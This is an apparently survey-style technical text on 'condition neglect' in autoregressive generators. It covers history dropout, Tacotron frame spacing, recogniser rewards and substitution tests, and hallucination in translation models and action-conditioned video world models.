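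The same research offers more direct evidence of what happens when the history predicts the next value too well. Pitch does not exist during silence or unvoiced sounds such as "s", and conventional systems fill these gaps with artificial smooth curves. When Wang and colleagues trained a feedback model on such data, its correlation fell to 0.211, even with 50% dropout, and it generated patterns similar to the artificial curves. In the Japanese experiment, without dropout, the curves lowered the correlation from 0.881 to 0.588.

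Wang suggests that the network could achieve a high likelihood just by continuing these artificial curves, which follow a fixed rule from frame to frame and filled about half the Japanese frames. If so, the problem came from the many frames that a model can predict from history alone. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the models without artificial curves also used a different output layer.

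### Scheduled sampling and a test with question marks

Wang and colleagues also tried scheduled sampling on the pitch model, replacing half the true values with generated ones. The correlation improved from 0.634 to 0.693, but the error rate in distinguishing voiced from unvoiced frames rose from 5.24% to 8.45%, and they considered the attempt unsuccessful.

Morrison and colleagues later got more favourable results when they replaced the 50% dropout in the same pitch model with scheduled sampling and made several other changes. Listeners thought that 57% of the original model's contours came from a real person, compared with 55% for the new version and 72% for real recordings. Dropout and scheduled sampling may therefore produce about equally natural pitch, but the other changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of either method.

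The same study gives a reason to distrust numerical comparisons with a recording. When Morrison and colleagues randomly swapped the pitch contours of words within a sentence, the result was closer to the recorded pitch than either model's output was. Yet listeners judged only 37% of these scrambled contours to be real. Several pitch contours can suit the same sentence, and a model scores poorly if it produces a different one from the speaker's.

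Morrison and colleagues also tested the use of the condition more directly by changing full stops in the text to question marks, or the reverse. Listeners then compared the generated contour with the unchanged recording. For the original model with 50% dropout, they chose the generated contour as the better statement in 60% of cases, but as the better question in only 43%. Morrison and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of questions in the training data. Deleting history makes a model rely more on its condition, but it does not correct such a shortage.

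### Spacing out the frames in Tacotron

Some speech systems weaken their history without deleting frames at random. Liu and colleagues argue that the text-to-speech model Tacotron learns to use its input text mainly because several parts of its design weaken the history.

Tacotron generates sound as a series of short frames and can predict several in a single step, a number called the *reduction factor*. With a factor of 5, the model receives only one frame in five as history, which Liu and colleagues compare to deleting 80% of frames at regular intervals. A longer frame shift, the time between frames, also makes the last frame less useful for predicting the next, because sound changes more in 12.5 milliseconds than in 5.

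Liu and colleagues measured this by calculating the average distance between the fed-back frame and the frames the model had to predict. They used LJSpeech, a set of 13,100 recordings of one English speaker, and scaled the sound features to a common range.

| Reduction factor | Distance at a 5 ms frame shift | Distance at a 12.5 ms frame shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.507 |
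| 5 | 0.516 | 0.751 |

The largest distance is 2.6 times the smallest, so copying becomes much less accurate as the frames move apart. But distance is only a rough measure of the text's information gain. If a sound changes at a steady rate, a model can predict the next frame well from the last few, even when the distance between frames is large.

Tacotron also restricts what the model can extract from each fed-back frame by passing it through the *prenet*, a small, narrow network with ordinary dropout. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a narrower prenet was critical for learning which part of the text to read, and another report of more pronunciation problems at a 5 ms frame shift. Ordinary dropout may work better here than on Bowman's words because it can easily damage the fine detail in a sound frame, whereas a word is either recognisable or not.

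In one set of tests, raising the reduction factor from 2 to 5 lowered the share of sentences with an error, such as a skipped word, from 16% to 10% in English and from 17% to 7% in Mandarin. This fits the theory that the errors came from the model's reliance on its own history, but a larger factor also means fewer steps per sentence, which gives the model fewer chances to lose its place in the text.

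Liu and colleagues cite the original Tacotron results, in which speech sounded better with a reduction factor of 2 than with the wider spacing of 5. They therefore looked for a way to make the model follow its text at the smaller factor.

### A recogniser that rewards recoverable text

Their solution leaves the history alone and adds a reward for using the condition. If the generated sound $\tilde{x}$ follows the text $s$, a listener should be able to work out the text from the sound. The mutual information between the two expresses this as a number:

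$$I(\tilde{x}; s) = \mathrm{H}(s) - \mathrm{H}(s \mid \tilde{x})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the text before hearing anything, and the second is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but any speech recogniser $q$ gives a limit:

$$I(\tilde{x}; s) \ge \mathrm{H}(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(s \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

The inequality holds because an imperfect recogniser gives the correct text a lower log-probability, on average, than an ideal one would. $\mathrm{H}(s)$ does not depend on the model, so training only has to raise the recogniser's probability for the correct text.

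Liu and colleagues trained a small recogniser together with Tacotron 2, a later version of the system, and added the recogniser's error to the usual loss. They gave the recogniser no language model to guess likely words from context, because that might have hidden mistakes in the sound. They also put an extra recurrent layer before the output. Without it, the text had such a direct path into the generated sound features that the model might have learned to pass the text to the recogniser without producing proper speech.

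They then tested the recogniser with and without history dropout, which deleted 20% of the fed-back frames. The paper does not specify what replaced those frames or whether frames were still deleted when the recogniser was in use.

| Training method | English sentences with an error | Mandarin sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reduction factor 2 | 16% | 17% |
| 20% of frames dropped | 15% | 12% |
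| Recogniser | 10% | 5% |
| Recogniser and 20% of frames dropped | 5% | 4% |
| Reduction factor 5, with neither | 10% | 7% |

Each test set had only 100 sentences, so one percentage point is one sentence. For English, dropping frames fixed one sentence, which is no evidence of an effect. If the results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 16 versus 5 errors in only one or two of every hundred experiments, and a difference as large as 16 versus 10, or 10 versus 5, in about one in five. The combined method therefore very probably helps in English, but the test is too small to show how much each part contributes.

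In Mandarin, the recogniser alone reduced the errors from 17 to 5, and adding history dropout fixed only one more sentence. Simply changing the reduction factor to 5 did almost as well, and in English it matched the recogniser exactly.

The weak result for history dropout is only weak evidence about heavier deletion, because the model still received four out of five frames and, when one was missing, had a memory of the frames before it. The pitch experiments used deletion rates of up to 75%.

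The recogniser's success suggests that a model can follow its text even with a strong history if the training objective rewards it enough for doing so. But Liu and colleagues do not discuss a gap in this reward. In training, the model receives true earlier frames, which already carry information about the text. A model that copied them would produce a slightly delayed version of the recording, which a recogniser could probably still transcribe. The objective measures all the information that the sound carries about the text, including what came through the history, while condition neglect concerns only what the text adds once the history is known.

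The recogniser may therefore have helped in another way, by keeping the model from fitting details of the sound unrelated to the words. Liu and colleagues draw this conclusion because, when the model was trained without the recogniser, the error on new recordings began to diverge from the error on the training recordings after about 10,000 steps, which did not happen when the recogniser was used.

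Neither method measurably reduced sound quality. The four versions with a reduction factor of 2 received average listener ratings between 3.83 and 3.92 out of 5, with uncertainties of about 0.15. Listeners heard only sentences that the systems had produced correctly, so the ratings don't reflect the failures.

### Animated characters that run in place

*MoGlow* generates each pose from the control signal, the previous ten poses (half a second of motion) and a recurrent memory. In early versions, the character kept running in place when the control signal called for no movement. This stopped when dropout on the previous poses was 50% or higher. The main version used 95%.

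At a dropout rate of 95%, all ten poses are missing in about 60% of training steps ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the model receives one pose every two steps on average. It almost never receives all ten during training. Dropout is off during generation, so the model then always receives all ten, yet it still generates convincing motion.

To test the effect of dropout, *MoGlow* compared this version with one that had no dropout and one that never received past poses. People recruited online watched short clips of a stick figure and rated how natural the motion looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The figure followed 20 paths from recordings that the models had not trained on and 7 synthetic paths, many of which involved walking sideways, walking backwards or standing still.

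| History dropout in training | Rating on recorded paths | Rating on synthetic paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.66 ± 0.16 | 2.1 ± 0.2 |
| 95% | 4.17 ± 0.11 | 4.0 ± 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.86 ± 0.16 | 3.2 ± 0.3 |

Real recordings scored 4.27, so the version with 95% dropout came close to human motion. It scored almost as well on synthetic paths as on recorded ones, while the version without dropout scored more than 1.5 points lower on the synthetic ones.

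The raters judged how natural the motion looked, not how closely it followed the control signal. The figure could not leave its path, because the system moved its root, a reference point on the ground, exactly as the control signal specified. The model only had to find body poses that fitted this movement. If it ignored the control signal, the poses and the movement did not match. For example, the legs ran while the root stood still. Such a mismatch would lower the rating, but so would jerky or physically impossible motion.

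Still, the ratings on synthetic paths are hard to explain unless the history was harmful. On those paths, a model given no past poses scored 3.2, more than a point above the model given a full history. The model with the full history scored higher on recorded paths, which suggests that past poses are useful for familiar commands but misleading for unfamiliar ones.

Exposure bias could also explain part of this pattern, since an unfamiliar path may lead a model into poses it has never seen, and a model without pose feedback is less exposed to such errors. But it does not explain the running in place very well, because a character that runs smoothly when it should stand is producing good motion for the wrong command. The running in place is the most direct evidence of neglect, but also the least precise, because *MoGlow* does not count how often it happened at each dropout rate.

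It is somewhat surprising that 50% was enough. At that rate, all ten poses are missing in only about one training step in a thousand, and in the go/stop example, deleting half of a long history barely raised the value of the command. The 50% rate may have been enough because a real pose goes out of date much faster than a go/stop state. A pose from a fifth of a second ago still shows that the character is running, but it is not a reliable indication of the exact position of the legs.

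Another version kept the 95% dropout but had one frame of explicit history instead of ten. The rating fell to 3.87 on recorded paths and hardly changed on synthetic ones, at 3.9. A longer history therefore helps once dropout has reduced the model's dependence on it. Even the version without past poses had some memory, because its recurrent layers received part of each pose as the model processed it.

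### The cost of deleting too much

Some deletion helped in all of these experiments, but the amount varied. Lorenzo-Trueba's voice model used 25%, Wang's pitch models used 50%, and *MoGlow* used 95%. A later version of *MoGlow*, trained on more varied motion, needed only 60% to produce smooth movement that still followed its control signal.

Deleting too much of the history removes information that the condition cannot replace. The text of a sentence does not determine the exact pitch at every moment, and a path on the ground does not specify which foot is in front. Without enough history, a model has to spread its probability over many possible continuations.

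The damage depends on how the system chooses its output. The 2017 pitch model picked the most likely value at each frame, and with less history its contours jumped more often between alternatives. Wang's later model averaged the possible values, which made the contours flatter instead. In the Japanese experiment, Wang measured pitch variation within a sentence at about 61 for real speech, 61.5 for the model with 50% dropout, and 57.8 for the model with 75% dropout.

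The 75% model had the better correlation, but Wang chose the 50% model for the listening test, reasoning that a flat voice would bother listeners more than a small loss of accuracy. Listeners rated the 50% model's intonation 3.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.57 for an ordinary recurrent network without feedback and 4.24 for speech with the recorded pitch.

Heavy dropout does not always make the output follow the condition closely enough, either. In *Singing Voice Synthesis Using Deep Autoregressive Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling* (2019), Yi, Ai and colleagues used a dropout rate of 75% to stop a singing system from copying its previous pitch and ignoring the score. The system's pitch differed from the written notes by about 19 Hz with a history of one to three frames, and by almost 22 Hz with four. Some difference is desirable because real singers slide between notes and use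 vibrato, but Yi and colleagues still worried that the result would sound out of tune.

They therefore corrected the pitch after generation, replacing its slow changes with the written notes and keeping fast movements such as vibrato. This reduced the difference from the notes to 8.5 Hz, and listeners preferred the corrected version. *MoGlow* similarly fixes the root to the path. Where a designer can specify exactly what the condition requires, imposing it directly may be more reliable than training a model to follow it. This works for a note or a position on the ground, but it is much harder for the pronunciation of a sentence.

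### Whether newer generators need the same measures

All these experiments date from 2015 to 2020, and most used recurrent networks that were small by current standards. They leave open whether speech and motion generators from 2025 and 2026 still need history dropout, wider frame spacing or an added recogniser. Scale alone would not remove the incentive to continue a predictable signal. A generator that produces the whole sequence at once has no earlier outputs to copy, so these remedies do not apply to it.

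The study of speech enhancement with acoustic tokens found that exposure bias still occurred in step-by-step speech models in 2025. This does not show whether such models still neglect their condition, which has to be tested by changing the condition and checking whether the output changes with it.

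## Tests of whether a trained model uses its condition

A *substitution test* replaces or removes the condition, keeps the history fixed and measures how the model's output changes. It follows from the definition of condition neglect, which is based on comparing a model's predictions for the same history under two conditions. The test requires only a trained model and some held-out recordings, but its result is easy to misread.

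### Shuffling the conditions

The simplest version needs no generation. Give the model the true history at every step of the held-out sequences and calculate its average loss. Then shuffle the conditions among the sequences, so that each keeps its own history and targets but receives another sequence's condition $c'$, and calculate the loss again. The result of the test is the rise in loss:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)\right]$$

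If a random condition does not raise the loss, the true condition is not helping the model predict these data. If the loss does rise, the model uses the condition to some extent, and comparing the rise with the condition's information gain shows roughly how much. A perfect predictor's loss must rise by at least the information gain, because with a random condition it can do no better than predict from the history alone. A smaller rise therefore means that the model uses its condition less well than it could.

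The go/stop character's command has an information gain of 0.141 bits per frame. One version of the character copies the last frame with 98% confidence. A second has learned the command weakly, with a copying weight of 3.9 and a command weight of 1.0. A third follows the command with 99% confidence and does not use the history.

| | Copies the last frame | Responds weakly | Obeys the command |
|---|---|---|---|
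| Loss with true commands, bits per frame | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Rise in loss with shuffled commands | 0 | 0.061 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy over all frames | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy where the command changes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Probability of the right answer where the command changes | 2% | 5% | 99% |

The weak model fails the test because its loss rises by less than half of 0.141 bits. But the standard is lenient, because a model with a command weight of 2.0 would pass with a rise of 0.152 bits, even though the character would still have only a 13% chance per frame of obeying "stop".

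Shuffling also produces combinations of condition and history that are rare or absent in the training data. The go/stop command disagrees with the last frame in 2% of real frames but in half of the shuffled ones. Half an English translation paired with an unrelated German sentence does not appear in the training data at all, so the data doesn't determine what a good model should do with it. A fairer test exchanges conditions only between examples with similar histories, or scores only the first step, where there is no history to conflict with.

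### Scoring the steps where the condition changes

The copying model is 98% accurate over all frames, even though it is wrong at every change of command. Scoring the changes separately exposes this failure. The test gives the model the true history up to each change and checks its next prediction. Later frames are less useful because by then the history reveals the new command.

A model that fails this test may respond slowly rather than not at all. Letting it generate the next second or two from the same starting point will show which. A model that predicted a switch in every frame would pass, so the tester should also count false switches in frames where the command stays the same. Real people may also lean back before they stop, which would let a model predict some changes from the history alone.

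A thousand frames contain only about 20 changes, so a measured success rate of 50% could be off by 20 points.

Average scores can also hide failures in translation, where the input sentence stays fixed while the model generates its output. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained German–English models on 160,000 sentence pairs plus about 21,000 mismatched ones. When the mismatched pairs were all different, the model scored 33.75 BLEU on the ordinary test set, compared with 33.65 for a model trained without them. But it produced unrelated translations for a third of 21 sentences from another source, while the model trained without mismatched pairs produced none.

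In another version, 21 source sentences each appeared 1,000 times with different, unrelated translations. That model scored 34.03 on the ordinary test set, the best of all, but produced repetitive nonsense for 76% of those 21 sentences. The nonsense is less surprising here because the model was trained on bad translations of the same sentences.

### Training a baseline on the history alone

A *history-only baseline* has the same design and training data as the main model but never receives the condition. For a controller, the baseline predicts the next action from past actions alone. The difference between the two models' losses on held-out data estimates the information gain of the condition, if both models are trained well.

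If the main model has a clearly lower loss than a model trained without the condition, it is using the condition. If the losses are equal, either the condition adds nothing or the main model has failed to learn it. Training another model with heavy history dropout can help separate these explanations. If that model predicts the changes from the condition, the condition is informative and the main model failed to learn it. If that model fails too, the condition may still be informative but hard to decode.

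A correct output is weak evidence that the model used its condition if the baseline would have produced it too. For example, a translation model that has written "New" in a sentence about American cities can often guess "York" without the source.

Agreement between the two models does not prove neglect. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, discuss a similar method by Ma, Li and Koehn (2018), who trained a translation model with a second decoder that could not see the source and measured the source's influence by how much the two decoders' predictions differed. Voita and colleagues object that a second decoder may reach similar predictions even when the main one uses the source. The obedient and copying go/stop models, for example, agree in 98% of frames, although the first uses only the command and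 the second only the history.

### Swapping the condition during generation

Loss tests use true histories, so they don't test free-running generation, where the model continues from its own output. That can be tested by generating several continuations of a recorded history under the original condition and several under a different one, then comparing the two groups. Continuations under the same condition also vary, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the model uses the condition only if it is larger than the variation within them. Using the same random numbers for both conditions reduces the noise.

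If a model's output differs between two conditions, the condition affects the output, but the output isn't necessarily right. A second check is whether each continuation fits its own condition better than it fits the other condition. Morrison and colleagues did something similar in their test with question marks. For video models, the equivalent is to change the action and compare the resulting motion.

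The judge also needs a baseline for unrelated outputs. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) measured the similarity between a translation and a reference by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. To find which scores indicated a hallucination, it shuffled the references and measured how similar unrelated sentences were to one another. The same method would work for other outputs, such as poses or pitch contours.

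If the two groups do not differ, the tester should check whether the condition should have made a difference. A character in mid-leap, for example, should land whatever the command is. If the groups differ at first and then converge, exposure bias may be responsible.

### Setting the history against the condition

Another test keeps the condition but replaces the history with one that contradicts the condition. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a German–English model trained on medical text. For each German source sentence, they measured the probability the model gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a "distractor", a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. In both cases, the model received the sentence's earlier words as history.

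On texts from other fields, such as subtitles and law, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than the wrong one only at the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar. So if the model starts a wrong sentence, its later predictions do little to penalise the mistake.

This also explains why widening a *beam search* can make translations worse rather than better. Beam search keeps several partial translations as candidates and finally chooses the one with the highest overall probability. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number of candidates from 1 to 50, the share of fluent but unrelated translations rose from 27% to 39%. With more candidates, an unrelated sentence is more likely to remain in the search after the first few words, the only point at which the model gives the right translation a much higher probability.

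On medical text, the later words followed a similar pattern, but the model scored the correct opening higher by a much wider margin. Only 1–2% of its medical translations were unrelated to the source, compared with 33–35% in the other fields. A model that relies too much on its history can therefore still rarely produce unrelated translations if it almost always starts correctly.

An unrelated prefix is an unnatural input, so a low score on such a test does not by itself prove that the model would fail in use. The result is stronger evidence here because the model also produced unrelated sentences on its own. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a line from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines". After the first wrong words, it was continuing from an unrelated prefix, as in the distractor test.

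### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Voita and colleagues examined the model's internals, using layerwise relevance propagation to measure how much each prediction depended on the source sentence and how much on the *prefix*, the part of the translation already written. Korakakis and Vlachos later applied the same method to scheduled sampling.

The method starts with the score of the word the model considers most likely and works backwards. At each layer, a unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

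$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} \, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and the formula leaves out constant terms. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and three inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2. The inputs receive relevances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the relevance that reaches the input words adds up to the original score. Parts of the network that do not fit this rule, such as attention, need an approximation.

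After rescaling the total to 1, the shares at step $t$ satisfy

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 1. Voita and colleagues calculated the later shares for English–French models, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. A falling share is not in itself evidence that the model neglects the source, because a longer prefix settles more of the grammar and leaves fewer source words to translate.

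The comparisons between prefixes and between models are more informative. When the prefix came from an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped at every position, even when the prefix was only one word long, so the model did not compensate by relying more on the source.

*Minimum risk training*, in which the model generates complete translations and training favours those that best match the reference, raised the source share with both the model's own prefixes and random ones. So did replacing 10% of the words in the prefix with random words during training. Replacing words in the source, rather than the prefix, made the model rely less on the source when it continued a random prefix.

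Voita and colleagues conclude that exposure bias makes a model rely too heavily on its prefix. Their results fit this explanation, but minimum risk training does more than remove the mismatch between training and use. It also rewards complete translations for resembling the reference, which a model that ignores the source can hardly achieve. Either effect could explain their results, as well as Wang and Sennrich's finding that this training reduced unrelated translations from 33% to 26% outside the medical field.

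Models trained on more data also relied more on the source, in a comparison of training sets from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. As the smallest model trained, the source share first fell and then rose. This is consistent with the theory of gradient starvation, which suggests that networks learn the easy regularities of the history first and the condition later, but the experiment does not test that cause.

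The method ignores negative contributions, so a source word that only rules out a wrong answer may count for nothing. Voita and colleagues chose this setting because the alternative gave results that seemed unreasonable to them. In her plain-language account of the work, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, Voita warns that the method can be inaccurate for single predictions and avoids statements such as "the source contributes 60%". The shares are useful for comparing models over many sentences, but they do not measure how many bits the source adds or what the model would do if the source were changed.

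*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) also objects that forcing a model to continue a random prefix produces "pseudo-hallucinations", which may differ from the hallucinations it produces by itself. The study therefore applied relevance propagation to real hallucinations. It also considers an explanation that does not depend on how much the source contributes overall.

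### Translations detached from their source

In translation research, a *hallucination* is usually a fluent output with little or no connection to the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found a way to trigger such outputs and showed that many common designs were vulnerable to it.

Raunak and colleagues used a version of this test. They translated a sentence and kept it only if the translation at least somewhat resembled the reference, with an adjusted BLEU score above 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then inserted a common word at the start of the source sentence and translated it again. If the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one, scoring below 0.01, they counted it as a hallucination.

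They ran it on two sets of 100 training sentences, with 30 different inserted words. One set contained the sentences the model had memorised most strongly, meaning those it translated much better when they were in its training data than when they were not. The other set was random. In the memorised set, 51 sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one in the random set.

This failure looks almost like the opposite of condition neglect, because changing one word of the source can greatly change the output. The model responds to the source, but its new output has no connection with the source's meaning. A substitution test that measured only how much the output changed would count this as a success, so the tester also has to check whether the output fits the source.

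Raunak and colleagues distinguish *detached* hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from *oscillatory* ones, which repeat the same phrases. Both can result from bad training data. After the team paired 21 English sentences with thousands of unrelated German sources, the model reproduced one of those English sentences exactly for 8 of 21 test sentences. The model had learned from its data to produce the same words whatever the source, and its own history need not have played any part.

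Other studies also suggest causes besides a dominant history. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often occur when the encoder, the part of the network that processes the source, is poor. A decoder can't make good use of a source that the encoder has represented badly.

To find out whether a model uses a source word, one has to change the word and see whether the output changes. Researchers have often looked instead at *attention weights*, which determine how much of each source word's internal representation goes into the next step of the calculation. In some hallucinations, nearly all the weight falls on full stops and end-of-sentence markers, but those positions may carry information about the whole sentence. Voita and colleagues found that even in ordinary translation, the end marker influenced the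 output more than any other source token. Voita calls the attention evidence "anecdotal" because it consists of a few examples and researchers have found different patterns even for the same type of model.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) found that a simpler method was better at detecting such translations in practice. It collected human judgements on 3,415 translations and compared several detectors. The best was the probability the model assigned to its own translation, which it calculates anyway. A low probability is a useful warning, but it does not identify which input the model failed to use.

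Large models also had this problem. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports hallucination rates well above 10% for some language pairs, mainly those with little training data and in translation out of English.

### Language models as translators

When a large language model translates, its prompt usually contains an instruction and often some example translations along with the source sentence. The model can therefore neglect the source in favour of the instruction or examples, not just its own earlier output.

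In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave each model five example translations and measured what contributed to its output. Their attribution method is related to the one that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues extended to cover both source and prefix in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. On average, the source contributed most and the prefix contributed more as it grew, as in the older systems. But in one failed translation, Tower, a model adapted for translation, copied the first example's translation word for word. In that case, the source being translated contributed only about a quarter as much as the example's source text.

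Zaranis and colleagues then tested whether a low source contribution could identify detached translations in general. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen detached translation has a lower source contribution than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Tower scored 97.3% from German to English and 88.7% from English to Russian. Llama-2, the general model from which Tower was built, scored 52.3% from English to Russian.

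The reason seems to be that Tower's failures were mostly copies of the examples, while Llama-2's were not. A low source share can therefore reveal one kind of failure and miss another. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and another language model supplied the labels, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine models' outputs rather than their internals. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) introduces HalloMTBench, a set of difficult test sentences, and separates *instruction detachment* from *source detachment*. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, instruction detachment covers translating into the wrong language or not at all, and source detachment covers adding or omitting content. This distinction is useful for substitution tests because a tester can change the instruction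 and the source separately.

Other papers define hallucination more broadly. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, including needless repetition and text left in the original language. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a high rate may be weak evidence that models ignore the source.

Clear cases of detachment from the source still occur in languages with little training data. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), several language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, into English, and in many cases every conversation in the medical test set was a hallucination. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, and some had the right topic but the wrong content. In a few, the models used a single key word from the source and invented the rest.

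These failures may arise partly because the model's history dominates, but they could equally well arise because the model doesn't understand the source. Results on Sylheti, a language related to Bangla, point towards the second explanation. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 15–17% of translations by five models with ordinary prompts, and in 12.6–13.8% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. The guidance made the source easier to interpret but didn't change how the models used their own output. However, the improvement was small, and each translation direction had only 200 test sentences.

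Sign language translation poses a similar difficulty because the condition is a video. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) cites earlier findings that translations often have little to do with the signing. The problem is worse in models trained without glosses, which are written labels for the signs. Simplicity bias would also predict this, because glosses make the condition easier to learn.

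In languages with plenty of data, the errors can be much smaller. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe outputs from commercial translation with language models. Some were refusals to translate swear words, which don't resemble the source in form but plainly respond to its content. Others added only a word or two. In one, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" attributed the program to North Korea, although the source named no country.

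Vasileva and Sim found that an automatic comparison of overall meaning could not reliably detect such additions. They also tried matching words between the source and the translation, then flagging any run of two or three translated words without a match. This misses single-word additions, but flagging every unmatched word would produce too many false alarms. Some additions are good translation, such as spelling out an acronym for readers who may not know it.

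This kind of detector can locate the added words but not their source. The model may have continued a familiar phrase from its training data, or an earlier sentence in the document may have named the country. A substitution test could distinguish between the two. If the tester put a sentence about Iran before this one and the translation still contained "North Korea", the model would be continuing the familiar phrase rather than using the earlier sentence.

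## Video models that continue past frames and neglect actions

An *action-conditioned world model* predicts what a camera will see after a given action. The history is the recent frames, and the condition is the action, such as a joystick movement, a camera path or commands to a robot's motors. Engineers use these models to plan a robot's actions. A program tries many action sequences in the model and sends the robot the one with the best predicted outcome. A model that neglects the action cannot help with planning, because it predicts the same outcome for every sequence.

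Videos from a model that neglects actions may still look fine. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish a generated video's plausibility and coherence over time from the consistency of the world it depicts. A clip of a robot arm reaching for a cup can be plausible and coherent even if the command was to pull back.

### Why video invites the failure

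Adjacent frames are nearly alike, so a model can get a low error by repeating the last one. In *DriftWorld*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a fast world model for robots and added a training term to stop it from ignoring the action and predicting almost no change.

Most pixels also do not depend on the action. If a robot's hand and the objects it touches fill 5% of the picture, and training averages the error over the whole picture, errors in that region get only 5% of the weight. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAER* that static background therefore dominates training. But once a network predicts the background well, the remaining errors there are small and lead to only small corrections. The background therefore probably delays learning about the action more than it prevents it. This problem is also smaller when the action moves the camera, because that changes nearly every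 pixel.

The most serious problem is that recorded actions are often predictable from the scene. Suppose a demonstrator moves an agent either towards a block or away from it. If both choices are equally common, the action provides one bit of information beyond the picture. If the demonstrator moves the agent towards the block 99% of the time, the action provides 0.08 bits, and if the demonstrator always does so, the action provides none.

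### How a world model becomes a model of the demonstrator

Nam and colleagues turn this last case into a derivation. Let $s$ be the current observation, $a$ the action, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the real probability that the next observation is $s'$. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Averaging over those choices gives

$$P_{\text{demo}}(s' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[T(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

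This is a forecast of what happens next when this particular demonstrator is in control. A model $\hat{T}$ has collapsed into predicting the demonstrator's behaviour if, whatever action it receives,

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) \approx P_{\text{demo}}(s' \mid s)$$

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$ and that each action has one certain result, $T(s, a)$. Then the collapsed model

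$$\hat{T}(s, a) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

makes no errors at all on the recordings, although the action $a$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If every demonstrator to the left of a block moves right, this model predicts a move to the right even when someone commands a move to the left. More recordings of the same behaviour would not expose the fault.

New pairings of situation and action would expose a model that ignores the action, because such a model makes a single prediction $h(s)$ for each situation $s$. If two actions $a$ and $a'$ have different results $T(s, a)$ and $T(s, a')$, then $h(s)$ cannot match both.

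The derivation shows only that the data can permit a collapse, not that a network will collapse. If the demonstrator varies even a little, ignoring the action increases prediction error. For example, if the demonstrator moves one unit right 90% of the time and one unit left otherwise, the best prediction without the action is 0.8 units to the right, with a mean squared error of 0.36, while a model that uses the action has no error. Using the action therefore still lowers the training loss, and a model that fails to do so has a learning problem such as gradient starvation.

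This argument relies on a coupling between the action and the present scene, so it does not require a long history. Most of the models that Nam and colleagues tested received only three past frames, and a model that saw a single frame could collapse in the same way.

### From pushing a block to avoiding it

Nam and colleagues tested for the problem by giving models trained on one task a different task in the same environment. In Push-T, an agent on a flat surface pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The demonstrators approach the block whenever they are far from it. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach one of four corner regions without touching the block, which often means moving away from it.

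The positions and movements in the new task are individually familiar, and only their combinations are rare. Nam and colleagues verified this with three statistical checks on each factor, such as the agent's position or the action. One required at least 95% of the new values to fall in regions where training values were denser than in the sparsest 1% of the training data.

The full benchmark has eight new tasks based on four original ones, with 400 recorded episodes for each new task. Stack-T requires the agent to turn the block the opposite way and lay it across the target. In the "anti-goal" version of Push-T, the agent pushes the block away from the target.

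Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a numerical summary of the next frame, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the frame itself. Each model was trained only on the original task.

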